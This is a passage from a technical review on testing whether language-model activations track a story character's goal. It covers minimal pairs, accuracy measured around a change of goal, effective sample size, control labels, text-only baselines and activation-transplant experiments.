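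Another approach lets all the parts of the state interact. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, trained one network to compress a model's activations up to the current token into 128 numbers, and a second to predict the next 128 from the current ones. While GPT-OSS-20B solved mathematics problems, these states stayed in one phase, such as manipulating symbols or checking a result, for many tokens and then switched. States that the researchers built from ordinary SAE or T-SAE features switched much more often. But the compressing network can use all the earlier activations, and its training favours states that are easy to predict, so this method too could create some of the steadiness rather than find it in the model.

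Interactions between individual features are easier to inspect. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) learned which features tend to follow others and found, for example, a strong link from nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" to nouns such as "brands". *MoRe* (2026) fitted layers of linked variables to Pythia-1.4B and found that, on mathematics problems, the links between layers were 5 to 7 times stronger with a window of 10 tokens than with one of 100. A longer window spreads the same influence over more positions, which may explain part of the difference.

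Links of this kind mostly describe which concept is likely to come next. For the ferry story, a model of interacting states would need a link through which the cancellation turns off Mara's goal of catching the ferry. The link would also have to avoid affecting Tom's goal, which would be possible only if the features recorded which goal belonged to whom.

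## How to test that a representation tracks a goal

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that seems to follow Mara's wish to catch the ferry. To claim that the direction tracks her goal, the researcher has to show five things, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. **Goal, not topic.** The representation differs between two stories about the same ferry in which Mara wants different things.
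2. **Persistence.** It keeps its value through sentences that don't mention the goal, such as "The radio plays an old song".
3. **Change.** It takes a new value soon after Mara changes her mind.
4. **Ownership.** It represents what Mara wants, and stays the same if only Tom's goal changes.
5. **Use.** Altering it changes what the model writes about Mara.

A model that retrieves the goal only when needed would fail the second test at "old" but could still continue the story perfectly. The five conditions therefore apply to individual representations, and a model may keep track of a goal without having one that meets them all.

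### Minimal pairs for the ferry story

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. In *They Infer What You Meant*, both messages in a pair end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the earlier text shows whether the sender wants praise or criticism, so a probe that reads the activations after the shared ending can't rely on the ending's words to tell which.

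The ferry story can work the same way. Every version below continues with "She searches the kitchen. The radio plays an old song. She", and only the opening changes.

| Test | First opening | Second opening | Mara's goal at "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different goal | Mara wants to catch the last ferry, not to stay with her brother. | Mara wants to stay with her brother, not to catch the last ferry. | Different |
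| Same goal, different words | Mara wants to catch the last ferry. | The final boat sails at nine, and Mara means to be on it. | Same |
| Goals swapped | Mara wants to leave and Tom wants to stay. | Tom wants to leave and Mara wants to stay. | Different |
| Order reversed, goals kept | Mara wants to leave and Tom wants to stay. | Tom wants to stay and Mara wants to leave. | Same |
| Goal abandoned | Mara wanted to stay at home, but now she wants to catch the last ferry. | Mara wanted to catch the last ferry, but now she wants to stay at home. | Different |

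The pairs work best together. A probe that only detects the most recently mentioned option would get the last pair right, because the current goal comes second in both openings. It would get the first pair wrong, because the rejected option comes second there. The reversed order also exposes a probe that reads the first goal in the text instead of Mara's.

Another pair of endings tests a change of goal that isn't marked by a word like "now". In the original ending, Mara hears that the ferry is cancelled and decides to call her aunt. In the other, the ferry is only delayed, so she may still want to catch it after the call. A representation that drops the ferry goal in both versions is probably responding to the new plan rather than to the cancellation.

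Even a representation that passes all these tests may not be specific to goals. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied stories in which a character looks away while something moves, leaving her with a false belief. They found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B that respond to whether her belief still matches the world. The same heads respond to an outdated photograph, and to a copied variable in Python code after the original has changed.

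The researchers then steered 22 of these heads on questions about beliefs. Directions calculated from belief stories shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 20.9 logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Directions from photographs shifted it by 23.2 and directions from code by 15.6, while shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the effect to less than 1. The heads seem to detect any kind of mismatch, although the model may also have other mechanisms specific to beliefs. A researcher checking a supposed signal for wanting to leave should therefore include texts in which something is due to leave but nobody wants anything, such as a ferry timetable.

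### Accuracy around the change

Suppose a story has 200 tokens and Mara's goal changes once, at token 181. A rule that copies the correct label from the previous token is wrong only at token 181, so it is right 99.5% of the time without using any activations. The rule needs the correct labels, so nobody could apply it to a new story, but it shows that overall accuracy means little for a variable that seldom changes.

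| Rule | All 200 tokens | First ten tokens with the new goal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the previous token's correct label | 99.5% | 90% | 1 token |
| Always answer "catch the ferry" | 90% | 0% | Never switches |
| Switch to the right goal eight tokens late | 96% | 20% | 8 tokens |
| Probe with random errors at 10% of tokens | 90% | 90% | Usually none |

The second and fourth rules have the same overall accuracy, but only the fourth responds to the change. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy measured just after the change and the delay in detecting it. They should also count false changes, because a probe that constantly switches back and forth will have a short delay.

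The delay must be measured from a token where the text has already revealed the change. In "decides to call her aunt", the text doesn't reveal the new goal until "call", but "cancelled" already casts doubt on the old one. There are therefore two delays to measure, which are how long the representation of the old goal takes to fade after "cancelled" and how long the representation of the new goal takes to appear after "call".

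*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* scores changes separately. Its decoder gave people's locations correctly at 99.6% of the steps where they changed and 98.5% of the steps where they didn't. But even good scores on changes don't show that the language model tracks anything, because the decoder carries facts forward itself and could work out the locations from the sentences alone. It located objects correctly 98.1% of the time when it received the language model's activations, and 98.5% of the time when it received only the input embeddings of the words in the current sentence.

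### Why 10,000 tokens may count as 101

Neighbouring tokens usually have the same goal label and similar activations, so each new token adds little information. R Documentation's *ESS* gives the usual formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between observations $k$ steps apart. If the correlation falls by a constant factor with each step, so that $\rho_k = \rho^k$, the sum equals $\rho/(1-\rho)$ and the formula becomes

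$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With 10,000 tokens and $\rho = 0.98$, the effective sample size is $10{,}000 \times 0.02/1.98 \approx 101$. For example, suppose that Mara has two possible goals and a 0.01 chance of switching at each token. Her goal then has a lag-one correlation of 0.98 and lasts 100 tokens on average, so 10,000 tokens contain about 100 separate stretches. Stan's *effective sample size* explains that the error of an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, not the number of tokens. Here the true error is about ten times what a researcher would calculate by treating the tokens as independent.

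This formula applies to an average. For the correlation between two unrelated signals, we replace $\rho$ with the product of their lag-one correlations. If both lag-one correlations are 0.98, 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 202 independent ones. A feature unrelated to Mara's goal would typically have a correlation of about 0.07 with it, positive or negative, compared with 0.01 if the tokens were independent. A researcher who searches 16,000 features will find some with much higher correlations by chance.

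Neuroscientists have the same problem, because brain recordings drift slowly. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that this drift can produce significant "nonsense correlations" between unrelated signals. One remedy is to compare each recording with behaviour from a different session. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* applies this comparison to simulated neurons whose activity changes slowly, and finds that the usual significance threshold, a t-value of about 2, is far too low. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses 1,000 random pairings to test whether neural activity predicts behaviour from its own session better than behaviour from other sessions.

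For stories, a researcher would cut all the texts to the same length and pair each story's activations with the goal labels from another story. This breaks the link between activations and labels, but both still change as slowly as before. Shuffling the labels token by token can reveal whether a measurement depends on word order, but it would be the wrong comparison here because the labels would then change so quickly that almost nothing could match them by chance. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) makes the same point about brain recordings and requires chance comparisons to preserve how the signals are correlated over time.

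Dependence between tokens also affects how to divide the data. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of tokens to training and 20% to testing, 96% of the test tokens will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A probe could then recognise the story and repeat the label it learned for the neighbour. All tokens from a story should therefore go into the same set, as should all versions of a minimal pair. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* divides its data this way, using 300 stories from each model for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. It also resamples whole stories to estimate uncertainty.

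Splitting the training and test data by story doesn't remove wording habits that all the stories share, which may have affected the chronic-emotion probe in Claude. *They Infer What You Meant* therefore also holds out wordings, training its probes on seven ways of expressing each intent and testing them on an eighth.

### Control labels

A probe can score well because of what it learns in training rather than what the activations represent. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang measure this effect by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels.

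*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps. The researcher first assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary, then gives every occurrence of the word that label. A probe that learns these labels must be memorising words, much as it could learn that "walk" is a verb without representing anything about grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

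$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the control labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorising words could explain most of its success. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

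The control for a goal probe has to match a shortcut that works on new stories, such as a character's name or the position in the text. Random labels for words don't suit goals well, because they change at nearly every token while a goal stays the same. Giving each story one random label wouldn't help either, because no probe could predict the labels of new test stories, so the control accuracy would be at chance however much the probe had memorised.

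*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often early in the reasoning, so a probe could score above chance by reading position alone. One control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by reading position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this second control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Both controls would be valuable for stories where Mara always changes her mind in the last sentence.

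Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probe that scored 74% on random labels for words, only 20 points less than on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information in a control task. This objection seems right, because the random labels depend only on the word, and activations do represent which word is at a token. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe has found nothing.

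### Baselines that use only the text

A simpler check is to predict the goal without the language model. For the first pair of ferry openings, a classifier that counts words must perform at chance, because both versions contain the same words. In *They Infer What You Meant*, such a classifier scored 48% on held-out wordings, where chance was 50%, while a probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 100% at layer 24. The design of the openings also affected results in the early layers. At layer 6, the probe scored 100% when particular words gave away the intent, but only 74% with the improved design.

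*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* uses a more demanding baseline. It uses a model's activations to predict what kind of event comes next in a story, and compares the results with predictions from a separate text-embedding model given the same text. One of the three kinds of event is a change within a character, which includes changes in thoughts and feelings as well as motivation. In all four models, the activations predicted the next event better than the text embeddings did, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also predicted several later events better than chance, but never reliably better than the embeddings did. Predicting later events may therefore require little more than a good summary of the text.

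Comparison with such a baseline shows whether the language model has already partly inferred the goal, so that a simple probe can read the result. It can't show that the activations contain information missing from the text, because the model computed them from the text. A careful reader of that text could always name Mara's goal.

### Transplanting a goal into another story

The fifth condition requires an intervention. For the ferry story, a researcher could run the model on both openings of a minimal pair and copy activations from the second run, the donor, into the first. Let $L$ be the logarithm of the probability of a continuation that fits catching the ferry, minus that of one that fits staying at home. The share of the difference that the transplant carries over is

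$$E = \frac{L_{\text{transplant}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{donor}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

If $L$ is 2 in the original, −1 in the donor and 0.5 after the transplant, then $E = 0.5$. Two comparisons would show whether the effect is specific. Transplanting activations from the version about the final boat, where the goal is the same but the words differ, should change nothing. If only Mara's goal differs in the donor, predictions about Tom should stay the same.

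Several studies have transplanted or steered related variables, with very different results.

| Study | Variable and intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* | A character's belief; last token copied after layer 56 | Donor's answer in 80 of 80 cases | Earlier layers gave a different answer, as predicted |
| Arghal and colleagues | Position of the goal or agent in a grid; one layer copied | New move in 0 of 456 runs | Copying every layer always worked |
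| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | Choice of move; last 12 tokens of reasoning copied | Donor's move in 20.8% of cases | Steering along one direction: 3.6%, the same as a random direction |
| *They Infer What You Meant* | Sender's wish for praise; steering in Qwen2.5-3B | Suitable replies rose from 65% to 98% | None of 48 random directions had as large an effect |
| *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* | Events that change relationships; steering in OLMo-3.1-32B | Share of events rose by 17 points or fell by 24 | The same method failed in Gemma |

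*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most directly about a goal. GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The researchers made a second grid with the goal or the agent in a different place, so that the model chose a different move, and copied activations between the two runs. Copying at layer 7, 15 or 23 never changed the move, even at the tokens that described the grid, but copying at every layer always did. In a control where both grids called for the same move, copying left the move unchanged all 144 times.

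The researchers conclude that the information is spread across layers, but the success of replacing activations at every layer is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Doing so at the tokens that describe the grid has almost the same effect as giving the model the other grid to read, and doing so at the last token copies the finished answer. Neither result would show where the model represents the goal between reading the grid and producing the answer.

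In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, which uses a similar task, transplanted text worked better than transplanted activations. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the written reasoning from another, the move that fitted the borrowed reasoning had a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original move had a probability of 0.13 to 0.17. The activation transplant may have worked less well because it covered only 12 tokens, so the model could still attend to the rest of the original text. A transplant limited to the radio sentence would have the same problem, so researchers should also block attention to the opening.

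A probe's success doesn't show where to intervene. In *They Infer What You Meant*, probes could identify the sender's intent perfectly at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, but steering there had almost no effect, while steering at layer 28 made every reply suitable. When the intent was whether someone wanted support or practical help, probes scored 71–86%, but steering did no better than steering in random directions. Tang and colleagues found a similar difference between tokens when they studied the tag that marks a removed object. Probes could detect the tag at both the object's name and the box number. Altering it at the name changed the model's answers wherever the removal came in the text, but altering it at the box number did not.

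An intervention can also change which text the model attends to rather than the content it holds. When Sahin and colleagues removed the false-belief signal at layer 41, later attention heads shifted from an object's old location to its current one. A transplant that makes Mara stay at home might similarly redirect attention to an earlier mention of staying. Recording the attention weights during the transplant would help distinguish this from a change to a stored goal. None of the interventions in the table changed one character's goal in a story with several characters.

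### When the probe fails at the radio sentence

Suppose a linear probe identifies Mara's goal at "ferry" and "She", but not at "old". The model may be retrieving the goal from the earlier text at "She", in which case the activations in the radio sentence would contain no trace of it. The goal may also be present in a nonlinear form. In the grid task, a linear probe identified the contents of squares with 39.1% accuracy for one grid size, while a small neural network reached 75.7% from the same activations. Or the probe may be weak, for example because it had too few training stories or learned a direction that applies only where characters act.

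| Further test | Recall from context | Nonlinear code | Weak linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the linear probe on many more stories, at tokens like "old" | Still fails | Still fails | Succeeds |
| Train a nonlinear probe at "old", with control labels | Fails | Succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| From "She" on, block attention to everything before the radio sentence | Predictions lose the goal | Predictions keep the goal | Predictions keep the goal |
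| Also transplant the radio sentence from a story with another goal | No effect | Predictions follow the new goal | Predictions follow the new goal |

*Expected results under each explanation.*

The nonlinear probe needs control labels and the pair with identical words, because a powerful probe might infer the goal on its own from traces of earlier words in the activation. The interventions in the last two rows avoid this problem, since the language model itself has to use whatever the radio sentence contains. Their effects can be large, as when Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention in layers 11 to 16 and a model's accuracy at retrieving bound words fell from 98% to 37%. A similar fall in a goal test would not show whether the model retrieves a stored goal or infers it again.

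A researcher can check the linear probe's sensitivity by adding a known direction to the activations at "old", with one sign for each goal, and retraining the probe. If the probe misses an added signal as strong as the one at "She", its failure on the real activations is little evidence that they contain no signal. If it detects an added signal a tenth as strong, a linear signal of ordinary strength is probably absent at that layer. The researcher has to repeat the test at every layer to rule out such a signal.

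### Which method can pass which test

The table below lists what each method could show in principle, if the language model represents the goal in a form the method can read. For methods that add their own memory, success at the radio sentence counts only if it comes from the language model's activations at that sentence.

| Method | Goal, not topic | Radio sentence | Change of goal | Right character | Effect on writing |
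|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | With labels for each character, or a measure of binding | By steering |
| Probe on a span | Yes | If the span is that sentence | No, one value per span | With labels for each character | By steering |
| Jacobian lens | If one word can express the goal | Yes | Yes | No | By swapping word directions |
| Text decoder | Yes, but it may infer the goal itself | Yes, with the same risk | Yes | Yes | Needs a separate transplant |
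| Switching-state model | If labels identify its states | Only after removing its memory | Yes, after a short delay | With a separate chain for each character | Needs a separate transplant |
| Standard SAE | If it learns a goal feature | If the signal is strong enough | Yes | If it learns a feature for each character's goal | By steering |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | With a probe on its codes | Only after checking the current activation | Yes, but not what changed | With a probe that includes binding | By replacing part of the activation |
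| Temporal SAE | If it learns a goal feature | If the signal is strong enough | Yes | If it learns a feature for each character's goal | By steering |
| Persistent SAE | If it learns a goal feature | From its new evidence, not its state | Late, if the feature decays slowly | If it learns a feature for each character's goal | By steering |
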